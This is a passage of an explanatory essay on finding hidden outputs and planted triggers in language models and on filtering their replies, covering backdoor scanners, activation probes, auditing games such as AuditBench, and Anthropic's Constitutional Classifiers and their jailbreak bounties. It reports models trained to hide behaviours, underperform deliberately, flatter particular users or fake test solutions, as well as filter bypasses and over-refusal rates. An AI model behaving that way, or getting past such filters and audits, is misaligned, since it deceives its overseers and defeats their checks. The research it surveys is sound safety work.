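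Importance sampling gave the better estimates, and both families beat random sampling. But Wu and Hilton point out that finding an input that produces a given output can be infeasible even when estimating that output's probability is easy. Their example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a standard way of scrambling data. Although nobody can feasibly find an input with a given hash, it is easy to estimate how often that hash occurs by treating the output as random. Testers might therefore detect a hidden output from a good enough estimate without finding the trigger, provided that activations on ordinary inputs contain some sign of it.

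*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) used the same three models and found that importance sampling often fails on the rarest outputs. The search finds no input that produces the output, so the estimated probability is zero, which a tester could easily mistake for safety. The method that recombines activations tends to overestimate the probability, especially for the rarest outputs.

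Their own method reaches a rare event in stages. A one-in-a-billion event, for example, can be split into nine stages that each have a one-in-ten probability. At each stage, the method keeps the activations closest to producing the target token, copies them, and varies the copies slightly. Its estimates were less biased than those from recombining activations, but more scattered from token to token. Which method scored better depended on how heavily the scoring penalised underestimates. A tester looking for something catastrophic might reasonably prefer overestimates to underestimates.

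Wu and Hilton suggest covering triggers by choosing a distribution of inputs broad enough to give some probability to everything the model could receive. A trigger of twenty arbitrary tokens would then have a probability of about 10^-100. The lowest rate in their tests was 10^-9, so the methods would have to work at probabilities about 91 orders of magnitude lower.

These experiments also concern single tokens, and a recipe might have 100,000. Several methods published in 2026 handle complete replies, including the one in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026). *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) shifts a model's activations to make harmful replies more common, draws 1,000 replies per query, and corrects for the shift. Its estimates generally agreed with those from brute-force sampling. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation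 in Language Models* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and redirects computation to the most informative partial replies as they are being written. It describes the analysis of rare events in language models as "at an early stage". All three methods start from a given prompt, so they can measure how dangerous a known prompt is but don't search for unknown dangerous prompts.

### Forecasting from smaller tests

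Developers could also extrapolate from prompts that almost work to prompts that do. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure the *elicitation probability* of each query, the chance that a single reply to it shows some unwanted behaviour. For n queries with elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one bad reply is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

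If each query has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a bad reply, a million queries have a 63% chance of producing at least one, even though no single query looks dangerous.

Much of the risk usually comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), and find that the highest score among n queries rises roughly linearly with log n. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extend it to larger n.

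For example, suppose the worst of 100 test queries has a probability of one in a million, and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of one in a thousand. If the straight line continues, the worst of 10,000 would have a probability of about 3%, and the worst of 100,000 about 18%. A developer who ran 1,000 queries and looked at one reply to each would probably have seen nothing wrong.

They tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku, and the versions of both from before they were trained as assistants. When they used a test of 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72% were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some misses were very large. The forecasts were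 too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed a bell curve.

Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts over gaps of up to a factor of a thousand, which is the gap between a million tests and a billion replies. But they simulated deployments of at most 500,000 queries, because checking a forecast about a billion would cost too much. They assume that real queries resemble the test queries and acknowledge that people trying to misuse a model may adapt to it.

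Forecasting can also miss a triggered recipe, because it relies on some queries coming close to producing the behaviour. If a model prints a recipe in response to one exact string and to nothing similar, its ten highest scores in a test could be the same as those of a model without a recipe. Forecasting is much more useful for a derived recipe, or for a memorised text that many different prompts each have a small chance of producing.

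### A game between attacker and defender

A tester who has the weights can examine them as well as try inputs, but may still miss planted behaviour. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in 2022, under cryptographic assumptions, that some models can carry planted behaviour that no efficient test will find, even if the tester can read every weight.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study an easier task for the defender. Instead of deciding whether a model has a trigger, the defender sees one particular input and has to decide whether it is the trigger. The models in their game are functions that answer every input with 0 or 1, and the game has four steps:

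1. The attacker chooses an original function f from some class F, and a distribution D of inputs.
2. Chance picks the trigger x* from D.
3. The attacker chooses another function f* from F that gives a different answer from f on x*, but differs from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs drawn from D.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a random input or f* with the trigger. The defender, who can read the function's full description, has to say which.

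A defender who guesses wins half the time. The trigger has to be random because an attacker who chose it could too easily make the change undetectable. The attacker also has to choose f before learning the trigger. Otherwise the attacker could start with a function that already had a trigger and remove it, and the defender could not tell which of the two functions had been altered.

For a defender with unlimited computing power, the result depends on the *VC dimension* of F. This is the largest number of inputs for which F contains a function giving every possible combination of 0s and 1s. It measures how flexible the class is. The best probability of winning that the defender can guarantee is

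max( 1/2, 1 − Θ(VC(F) × ε) )

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". The defender is therefore nearly sure to win if ε is much smaller than 1/VC(F).

To win, the defender uses a sample of the function's answers to learn what it normally does, predicts its answer on the suspicious input, and compares the prediction with the real answer. Each sample has to be small enough that it probably misses the inputs where f and f* differ. The defender repeats this with fresh samples, and if most of the predictions disagree with the real answer, the input is probably the trigger.

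By this measure, a rare trigger is easy to detect. A billion 16-bit parameters have 2^(16 billion) possible settings, so the VC dimension of yes-or-no models of that size is at most 16 billion. If D consists of random sequences of twenty tokens and the attacker changes the answer to only one of them, ε is 10^-100. VC(F) × ε is then below 10^-89, so the defender almost never loses.

However, the general strategy takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues prove that detection is feasible for a defender with realistic computing power whenever an efficient algorithm can learn the class from examples. They also prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that detection is infeasible for the class of all circuits of reasonable size, which includes almost anything a computer can calculate quickly. So no efficient detector works for every program, but one might still work for the models that ordinary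 training produces.

Decision trees show how such a detector could work. A decision tree checks one bit of the input after another until it reaches an answer. If the tree is small and the inputs are random, the tree answers nearly all of them after a few checks. An answer reached only after 100 checks applies to one input in 2^100, so a defender can flag the input by counting the checks. This takes no longer than running the tree once. Christiano and colleagues call such a defence *mechanistic*, because it uses how the function reached its answer, and they say few examples are known.

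Even a perfect defender in this game would recognise the trigger only when someone used it. Recognising it then could stop a model from printing a recipe, but it wouldn't help a developer find out before release whether the model contained one.

### Searching what the model learned from

Unlike the defender in the game, developers have the training data. Christiano and colleagues suggest that access to the whole training process might be enough to detect a trigger even if nobody could detect it from the finished model. A model that reproduces a long text word for word was usually trained on many copies of it, so a developer could search the training data for long passages that recur and examine the unusual ones.

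Such a search can miss a derived recipe. Most people who download a model also can't do the search, because they get the weights without the training data.

Microsoft's researchers tried to find planted triggers by extracting memorised training data from the model itself. *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) argues that a practical detector must assume nothing about the trigger or the behaviour, because models with planted triggers behave normally under almost all conditions. Their scanner relies on two findings quoted in TechRadar's *As adoption grows confidence in safeguards must rise with it*. Models with planted triggers tend to memorise the examples that taught them the behaviour, and the trigger produces unusual patterns in their output probabilities and in the components that relate each token to earlier ones. The scanner extracts memorised text, picks out suspicious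 strings, and ranks them by how strongly they produce these patterns.

According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner identified 36 of 41 models with a planted trigger and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as about 20%. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. In a harder test, the planted behaviour was to write insecure code, so the output varied, and the scanner recovered a working trigger in most but not all of six models.

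The scanner works best on fixed outputs, according to OffSeq's *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, and a hardcoded recipe is a fixed text. But the scanner needs the model's files, so outsiders can't use it on a model that a company offers only through a website. It also depends on the model reproducing the memorised examples when it writes freely.

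Planted behaviours don't always show up in what a model writes without a prompt. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose planted behaviour appeared when a user seemed obsessed with a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. The researchers had the model write 512 short texts without a prompt, and only one was related to the planted behaviour. It was an ordinary question about the title of the fourth book, which would not have triggered the behaviour. This tested the scanner's premise, not the whole scanner, and the trigger was the way the user talked rather than a fixed string. Instructions for building an AGI might also come out more readily if the model had memorised them more thoroughly.

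### Reading activations and retraining the model

Researchers can also look for the effect of a trigger in a model's activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a fixed number and adds up the results. A high total means the model is probably about to show the planted behaviour. Researchers choose the fixed numbers by comparing activations from two contrasting sets of texts.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that probes on models with planted triggers reached an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a randomly chosen case of the planted behaviour scored higher than a randomly chosen ordinary case more than 99% of the time. Some of the probes worked even though the texts used to build them contained no information about the trigger. This is encouraging, but according to the paper, a model from a different family, or one trained specifically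 to defeat a known probe, might not give the same signal.

In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers at Inria in Paris studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters in which a trigger, a fixed string of tokens, makes the model continue an English text in French or German. They used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many *features* that are often easier to interpret. Some features distinguished prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. Switching off certain features suppressed the change of language, and activating some of them produced it without the trigger.

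That last result suggests that a tester might be able to get a hidden recipe without finding the trigger string, by activating an internal feature instead. But the Inria researchers knew the trigger and could compare activations with and without it. A tester who doesn't know it has to decide which of many features to try, and the features that recognised the trigger weren't necessarily the ones that controlled the output.

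Fine-tuning may also bring out hidden behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 models with planted behaviours, comparing each with an ordinary 14-billion-parameter model. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour in more than half of its replies to suitable prompts, and clearly more often than the ordinary model did. Seven passed, and the fine-tuning method worked on all seven. It was reasonable to exclude models whose behaviour was never properly planted, but the screening also means the result applies only to behaviours that appear reliably. With only seven models, a method that fails a third of the time could still succeed on all of them by luck.

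Fine-tuning can also put text into a model, so a tester has to show that an output was there before. For a long text, it would help to train only a few parameters, because they can't store much. Tan and colleagues measured at most 3.4 bits per parameter for small adapters, and at that rate 10,000 trained parameters can store only about 4 KB. If a model fine-tuned this way printed a coherent megabyte of code, nearly all of it would have to come from the original weights or be worked out as the model ran. A recipe of a few kilobytes could fit in the trained parameters, so this method couldn't show that it was there before.

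### Audits with a planted secret

In an auditing game, one group plants a secret in a model and another tries to find it. In a 2025 game run by Marks and colleagues, three of four human teams discovered a model's hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in how its training rewarded it. In another 2025 game, run by Taylor and colleagues, investigators who could only exchange text with the models failed to identify which ones were deliberately underperforming. Games with people are hard to repeat, because a team that has learned the answer can't play the same game again.

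In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three families of models to use a piece of knowledge but deny having it. One model replied as if the user were a woman but, when asked, denied knowing the user's gender. An AI auditor then tried to guess the secret using various techniques. In every setting, the most effective technique was to write the first words of the model's reply and let the model continue, which doesn't require access to the weights.

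In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made the largest comparison so far. They gave each of 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in discussions of policy or inventing citations about AI safety. The models rarely disclosed their behaviour. An AI agent running Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It finished each run with ten guesses, and the run succeeded if any of them was right.

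The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0%. It used another model to write many varied openings, which the target model continued as plain text instead of answering as a chatbot. Tools that read or changed the target's activations did worse than the best text-only tools, and one activation tool lowered the success rate to 22.3%.

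The agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the target model. Averaged over all the tools, the agent found the hidden behaviour in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which group most resembles a model with a real hidden behaviour. Even the hardest group may be too easy, because Sheshadri and colleagues planted every behaviour by narrow fine-tuning, which tends to leave visible traces.

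These rates allow a rough estimate of how much a clean audit should reassure a developer. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model hides something of this kind. If an audit would find it 58% of the time and never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers the chance to about 4.5%. If the audit would find it only 22.2% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance to about 8%.

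Repeating the audit helps less than one might expect, because the agent tends to miss the same things each time. Using conversation alone, it found a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but it found one model's scepticism of AI regulation, which appeared only when the model discussed specific laws, in 1 of 16. Tools that read activations raised this to 8 or 14 of 16, depending on the tool, and some tools that only exchanged text raised it to 15.

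The agent rarely found a behaviour that depended on who was asking. Some models gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. When a tool made these models write what a *user* might say next, they often produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic. With this clue, the agent succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two of the models. Generating user messages may therefore show when a model behaves differently, even if asking it about its behaviour doesn't. But this may work less well when the trigger is a string of arbitrary tokens, because people put those in prompts less often than they mention an employer.

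### Nothing to compare with

In all of these studies, somebody knew what the right answer was.

| Method | Parameters | Access needed | Result | What the researchers knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation (Sheshadri and colleagues) | 70 billion | Chat | 35.5% of runs | The planted behaviour, to mark the guesses |
| Continuing varied openings (Sheshadri and colleagues) | 70 billion | Chat and plain-text continuation | 58.0% of runs | The planted behaviour, to mark the guesses |
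| Microsoft's scanner (*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*) | 270 million to 14 billion | Weights | 36 of 41 models | Which models had a trigger, to mark the results |
| Feature analysis (*LLM Forensics*) | 1 billion and 8 billion | Activations | Near-perfect separation of prompts | The trigger |
| Fine-tuning (*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*) | 14 billion | Weights | 7 of 7 screened models | The planted behaviour, to screen the models |

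Knowing the answer matters most when the output is a text. If testers had a copy of the recipe, they could search the training data for it. They could also feed it to the model after any prompt and measure the probability of every token, as Cooper and colleagues did with passages from books, without waiting for the model to produce the recipe itself. But nobody has a recipe for AGI, and testers who found a model reciting an unfamiliar technical document would still have to work out whether it was one.

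Someone looking for an AGI recipe has the right guess from the start but lacks a way to check it. Sheshadri and colleagues observed the opposite difficulty in AuditBench, where the agents could easily check a guess against the evidence but struggled to come up with the right one. In one case, a model secretly faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing in the answers to the tests. A tool that reads activations pointed to the input and output formats of programming contests. The agent saw this clue but kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

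Microsoft's approach suffers least from this, because testers can run the scanner without knowing what the hidden output is about. If it recovers a trigger, they can enter the trigger and read the output. A developer could estimate how well such a search works by planting harmless texts of a similar length in copies of the model and counting how many a separate team finds. If the team found 95 of 100, that would be good evidence that the search finds texts stored in the same way. It would be weaker evidence that the search finds texts that got into the model by accident or that somebody had tried to conceal. It would be no evidence about a recipe the model could derive, because there would be no stored text to find.

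## Filtering what the model writes

A developer who can't tell what a model contains can still check each reply before a user sees it. An *output filter* is a separate program that reads what the model writes and blocks any text it classifies as harmful. It checks only the text, so it works the same way whether the model recites a recipe or derives one, and nobody has to know the trigger in advance. However, the filter runs alongside the model on a company's computers, so anyone who downloads a model's weights can run the model without it.

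### Matching a known text

Filtering is easy if the developer has a copy of the forbidden text. The filter can index every run of, say, 50 consecutive tokens in that text and block any output that contains one of them. An ordinary reply almost never shares 50 consecutive tokens with a particular document by chance, so the filter would block very few harmless outputs (*false positives*).

Small copying errors don't defeat this method. A text of 100,000 tokens contains about 100,000 overlapping 50-token runs. If the model's copy has ten errors, each error changes at most 50 runs, so about 99.5% of the runs still match. The filter can block any output in which a large share of the runs match.

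*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) calls a rule of this kind *syntactic* because it concerns only which symbols appear and in which order. A *semantic* rule concerns what the text means or does. A program can check a syntactic rule with certainty, but a text can satisfy the rule and still have the forbidden meaning. For example, a French translation of a recipe would keep its meaning but share hardly any runs of symbols with the English original.

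The bigger problem is that nobody has a recipe for AGI to put in the index. A company could index its own confidential notes and training code, which would stop a model from reproducing them word for word. It could also index all its training data and block every long copy, which would catch a text the model had memorised by accident, even if nobody had noticed it in the data. But this would also block laws, software licences and standard code, which people have good reasons to ask for, and it would miss a recipe the model worked out itself, because there would be no original to match.

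### Scores and thresholds

When the forbidden content has no fixed wording, developers use a *classifier*, a model trained to score how likely a text is to be harmful. The filter blocks the text if the score is above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold blocks more harmful texts but also more harmless ones. A better classifier makes fewer mistakes of both kinds, but with any given classifier, the developer has to accept more of one kind to get fewer of the other.

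If the score were an accurate probability p, the best threshold would follow from the costs of the two mistakes. Write H for the cost of letting a harmful text through and C for the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking is better when

p × H > (1 − p) × C, so p > C / (C + H)

If missing a harmful text is 99 times as bad as wrongly refusing a harmless one, the filter should block everything with at least a 1% chance of being harmful. If it is a million times as bad, the threshold drops to about one in a million. Classifiers rarely give reliable probabilities that small, so developers usually measure error rates on test data and use those to set the threshold. This reasoning still explains why a company might block many requests that are almost certainly innocent, which Anthropic does on purpose and calls a "safety margin".

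### Classifiers for chemical and biological weapons

The best-documented filters of this type are Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which are meant to stop Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which has one classifier for prompts and another for replies. Both learn from a *constitution*, a list of plain-language rules about permitted and forbidden content. For example, the rules allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas (Anthropic, *Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025). A language model without safeguards writes many prompts and replies in each category, which the researchers reword and translate for variety. The researchers then fine-tune a language model to tell the two categories apart.

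The reply classifier gives a new score after every token, estimating how likely the finished reply is to be harmful. Because the filter can't undo a decision to stop, what counts is the highest score so far:

s(t) = max over τ ≤ t of σ(z(τ)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here z(τ) is the classifier's raw output after token τ, and σ turns it into a number between 0 and 1. The reply stops at the first token t where s(t) exceeds the threshold. A longer reply therefore gives the filter more chances both to catch something harmful and to stop the reply by mistake.

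The user keeps whatever text appeared before the filter stopped the reply. During one round of testing, a software error also let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply. That is about a hundred words, which would hold only a fragment of a laboratory protocol but is enough for one of the insights that Carmack expected to fit on the back of an envelope. A filter could avoid this by holding back each reply until it was complete, but users would have to wait longer.

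Anthropic paid outsiders to attack a prototype. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a *universal* bypass, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly every question in an area. No strategy they submitted got answers to all ten of the forbidden questions they were given with at least half the detail that an unprotected model gives. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, which made it too strict to use.

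In a sample of the testers' prompts, Claude gave harmful answers to about 14% with only its usual safety training. The prompt classifier reduced this to 2%. Adding the reply classifier stopped about three quarters of the remaining harmful answers, reducing the rate to 0.5%.

Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version aimed at chemical weapons. They tried many combinations of thresholds and kept the one that caught the most attacks within fixed limits on false positives. One limit allowed refusals to rise by at most 0.5 percentage points on a public collection of real chatbot conversations. This version blocked over 95% of attack prompts that used techniques missing from its training data, compared with 14% for Claude alone. It required 23.7% more computation. Refusals on ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of the 5,000 conversations sampled, which could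 have been chance. Refusals rose more noticeably on harmless chemistry questions.

In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to try to break a protected model. The 339 participants who got past at least one of eight questions made more than 300,000 attempts in total. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, and one of them had found a universal bypass. An automatic grader told participants whether each answer was detailed enough, which is help a real attacker wouldn't have.

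Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe the successor. Some replies look harmless by themselves but not next to the request, so a single classifier now reads both together. To save computing power, a linear probe first scores all traffic, using activations that the protected model computes anyway. It passes about 5.5% of the traffic to the full classifier, and a weighted average of the two raw scores decides the outcome:

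z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)

A high score from the probe leads only to a closer check, so its threshold can be low without causing many refusals. Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs:

| Design | Attempts by testers | Serious bypasses found | Computing cost (oldest design = 100) | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
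| One classifier that reads both | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

A bypass counted as serious if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

The clearest improvement is that the final system needs less computing. Anthropic says it adds only about 1% to the computing needed to run a model. Anthropic also describes the system's 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. However, the older design refused only 0.073% of traffic when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt it, so most of that drop can't be due to the new design.

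The evidence for better security is weaker than it looks in the table, because serious bypasses were rare. At the oldest design's rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up 3.7 serious bypasses on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The difference between 13 and 1 could therefore be partly luck. Testers also had different rewards and questions for some of the designs. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal bypasses for the version with two external classifiers, though they needed considerable effort and automated tools. Testers found no universal bypasses for the final version.

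Getting past a filter can also make the model's answers worse. Two bypasses that Cunningham and colleagues examined lowered Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions from 74% to 49% in one case and 32% in the other. Losses that large would probably ruin a recipe the model had to derive, but the researchers expect attackers to find bypasses that do less damage.

### When almost every request is harmless

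Even an accurate filter is usually wrong when it flags something, if harmful requests are rare enough. Say that 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, and that a filter catches 95% of those but also flags 0.1% of the rest. Of 10 million requests, 1,000 are harmful, and the filter catches 950 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 9,999,000 harmless ones. The share of its flags that are correct is

950 / (950 + 9,999) ≈ 0.087

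or about 9%. More than nine flags in ten are mistakes, although the filter makes a mistake on only one harmless request in a thousand.

Moving the threshold changes this share a great deal. The middle row below is the filter just described, and the other rows use invented but plausible error rates for the same filter:

| Threshold | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
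|---|---|---|---|
| High | 700 of 1,000 | 1,000 (0.01%) | 41% |
| Medium | 950 of 1,000 | 9,999 (0.1%) | 9% |
| Low | 990 of 1,000 | 99,990 (1%) | 1% |

Whether 9% is good enough depends on what happens after a flag. If a flag only blocks the answer, the filter inconveniences about ten innocent people for each harmful request it stops, which may be reasonable if it helps prevent a chemical attack. If the company closed the account or called the police, most of the people affected would have done nothing wrong.

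A second filter can help. If it had the same error rates as the first, examined only the requests the first had flagged, and made its mistakes independently, about 99% of the requests flagged by both would be harmful. In practice, two filters tend to make some of the same mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe agreed less closely with an external classifier than two external classifiers agreed with each other, which helps explain why combining the probe with a classifier worked better.

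Requests that would make the model write a recipe for AGI are presumably much rarer than 1 in 10,000. If they made up one in a billion, and a company handled a billion requests a day, the original filter would flag about a million harmless requests for every real one. Spending one minute on each flag would take more than 2,000 people working eight hours a day, and they would need to be able to recognize a recipe.

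### Code and Rice's theorem

A recipe would probably include code, and code is dangerous because of what it does when somebody runs it. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved a limit on predicting what a program will do. Rice's theorem covers any property that some programs have and others lack, and that depends only on what a program does, not on how it is written. No procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has such a property.

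No filter can tell, for every program, whether it will ever print a certain forbidden text. If such a filter existed, we could use it to find out whether any program P eventually stops. We would write a second program that runs P without showing its output and then prints the forbidden text. The second program prints the text only if P stops, so the filter's answer would reveal whether P stops. Turing proved that no general method can determine this for every program.

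Glukhov and colleagues apply the theorem to language models, which can write programs as well as prose. If a company forbids programs that behave in certain ways, no filter can correctly judge every program the model might write. They acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real systems, because real computers have limited memory and models write outputs of limited length. A filter could in principle work through every case, though not in any reasonable time. They argue that the problem is still hard in practice, and give detecting malicious software as an example.

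But the theorem rules out only a filter that is right about every program. A filter can block every forbidden program by refusing any program it can't prove harmless. It might, for example, allow only programs that combine a few approved operations and always finish. Such a filter would be less useful because it would also refuse much ordinary software. Glukhov and colleagues describe the extreme version, in which the company approves every possible prompt and output in advance. The model then works as a large lookup table, much like Block's machine, and checking all the combinations could take an unreasonable amount of work.

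Glukhov and colleagues also prove a result that does apply to outputs of limited length. It assumes that the user and the model may share a private code that the filter doesn't know, that the model can apply any such code accurately, and that the filter must forbid any text the user could decode into something forbidden. Any harmless-looking text might then be a forbidden one in code, so the filter has to allow either everything or nothing. The last assumption sets a demanding standard. They note that the result doesn't cover filters that consider the user's request as well as the reply, as Anthropic's 2026 classifiers do.

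### A theorem about output filters

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that a filter can fail even when it has more computing time than the model it checks. For every language model M, there is another model M′, about as fast as M, whose outputs are harmful by some measure, yet no efficient filter can distinguish them from ordinary outputs of M. An efficient filter may run for longer than the model, but not for long enough to break the cryptography that the proof relies on.

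For any such filter,

P(filter blocks an output of M′) − P(filter blocks an output of M) ≈ 0

A filter that blocks 0.1% of M's harmless outputs would therefore catch only about 0.1% of M′'s harmful ones. To catch 95% of the harmful outputs, it would have to block about 95% of the harmless ones too. Changing the threshold would not help, because the classifier would do no better than chance.

The proof assumes that *time-lock puzzles* exist. These are puzzles that can be set quickly but take a fixed, long time to solve, even with many computers working at once. The formal version of the theorem depends on a particular puzzle that Ronald Rivest and colleagues proposed in 1996. Nobody has proved that puzzle secure, and a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break it.

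The theorem also depends on a specially built model and a specially built measure of harm. It proves that such a pair exists, but not that any company's model is like M′ or that real-world harm follows such a measure. The measure represents how things would turn out in the world, and in the proof, working it out can take far more computation than any filter could do. Ball and colleagues point out that output filters are trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise, so their theorem is compatible with a classifier that blocks 95% of attacks about chemical weapons. If the assumption holds, the theorem rules out a filtering method that works for every model and every kind of harm.

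Ball and colleagues conclude more broadly that "an aligned AI system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgment" and that external filters can't make a model safe. That conclusion goes further than the theorem, since a filter can be very useful without a guarantee. They reply to the charge that their examples are contrived by pointing to past security failures. A flaw in contracts on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network, had once seemed a theoretical curiosity, but in 2016 a thief used it to take more than $60 million. This is a fair warning to a developer who suspects that somebody has deliberately hidden a recipe in a model, because that person might also design the model to get past a filter. It is less relevant to text that a model memorised by accident.

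### Recognising a working recipe

Classifiers that filter weapons information depend on a kind of knowledge that nobody has about AGI. Sharma and colleagues had a model without safeguards write forbidden answers, then used some to train the classifiers and others as a standard for judging attacks. Their automatic grader checked each answer for specific details, such as particular materials or procedures. For AGI, developers have no confirmed examples to train on and no list of details to check for.

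Developers could train a classifier on the general subject instead, but a recipe would look like ordinary machine-learning research. It might contain code for preparing data, a training program, a list of settings, and advice on what to do when training becomes unstable. Students and engineers ask for all of these every day. If 1% of requests concerned machine learning and one in a billion would produce a recipe, blocking the whole subject would mean refusing about 10 million requests for each recipe stopped.

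Biology has a milder form of this problem. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) warns that skilled attackers can make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. Anthropic at first blocked almost all biology questions to Fable 5, and an August 2026 update cut the number redirected to a weaker model by about 85%. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that outside evaluators' science questions were redirected in the same way. But biologists can at least name the dangerous organisms and techniques, whereas a recipe for AGI might differ from a routine training program by a few lines that nobody has yet recognised as important.

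Each part of a recipe might also be harmless on its own. Glukhov and colleagues argue that a filter which judges each reply separately can't prevent a user from combining permitted replies into something forbidden. For example, a better way to filter data and a faster training method are both useful to anyone who trains a model, and neither is an AGI. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the user has to know which parts to ask for and how they fit together. That is a serious obstacle when the recipe is for AGI, because knowing the right combination may be most of what makes the recipe valuable, and someone without a recipe would mostly be asking for parts at random.

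Filtering is also less reliable when a single reply can contain the whole recipe. Making a chemical weapon takes many steps, so an attacker needs many detailed answers. In a simplified calculation, Sharma and colleagues assume that an attacker as good as their best tester has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, so the chance of getting 20 in a row is about 0.004%. A hardcoded recipe might need only one reply to get through. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance, 14 attempts would give the attacker slightly better than even odds. However, the filter would have many chances to interrupt a recipe of 100,000 tokens, and a company can investigate a user who repeatedly triggers it.

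Even an expert who read the whole text might not be able to tell whether its instructions would work. Anthropic observes that someone with instructions for a weapon could test them only by trying to follow them, which is far harder than using an automatic grader. Ball and colleagues likewise note that sometimes the only way to judge an action's harm is to carry it out.

Training programs usually run for a fixed number of steps and then stop, so Rice's theorem is not the main obstacle to recognizing one that produces an AGI. A filter could in principle run the program and test the resulting model. But even with the thousandfold saving considered earlier, that would take 100 chips nearly three months, and a filter has only seconds to decide about each reply. If the instructions worked, the test would also build the AGI that the filter was supposed to prevent.

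A filter that can't distinguish working recipes from failed ones must either let both through or block a whole area of machine-learning research. Anthropic faced a smaller version of this choice in 2026, when it limited Fable 5's help with building frontier models.

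## Anthropic's 2026 limits on help with building frontier models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. The model has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted partners can use, but Anthropic added classifiers to keep the public from using it in high-risk areas. One classifier is meant to detect requests about developing frontier language models, the most capable models of their time. It is much closer to a filter against instructions for building an AGI than the weapons classifiers are, but it does not assess whether the instructions would work.

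### The original rule

Fable 5 had visible safeguards for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training another model on a model's outputs to copy its abilities). If a classifier flagged a request in one of these areas, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user saw a notice. Anthropic's launch announcement listed only these areas. The limit on help with AI development appeared in the 319-page system card, which describes the model's tests and safeguards. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, credits Jonathon Ready with drawing attention to it.

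An essay written the day after the release, *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026), reproduces the original wording in full. The limit applied to requests "targeting frontier LLM development", where LLM stands for large language model. The card gave three examples:

- pretraining pipelines, which prepare text and feed it to a model during the first and longest stage of training
- distributed training infrastructure, which spreads one training run over many chips
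- the design of accelerators, such as GPUs.

Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

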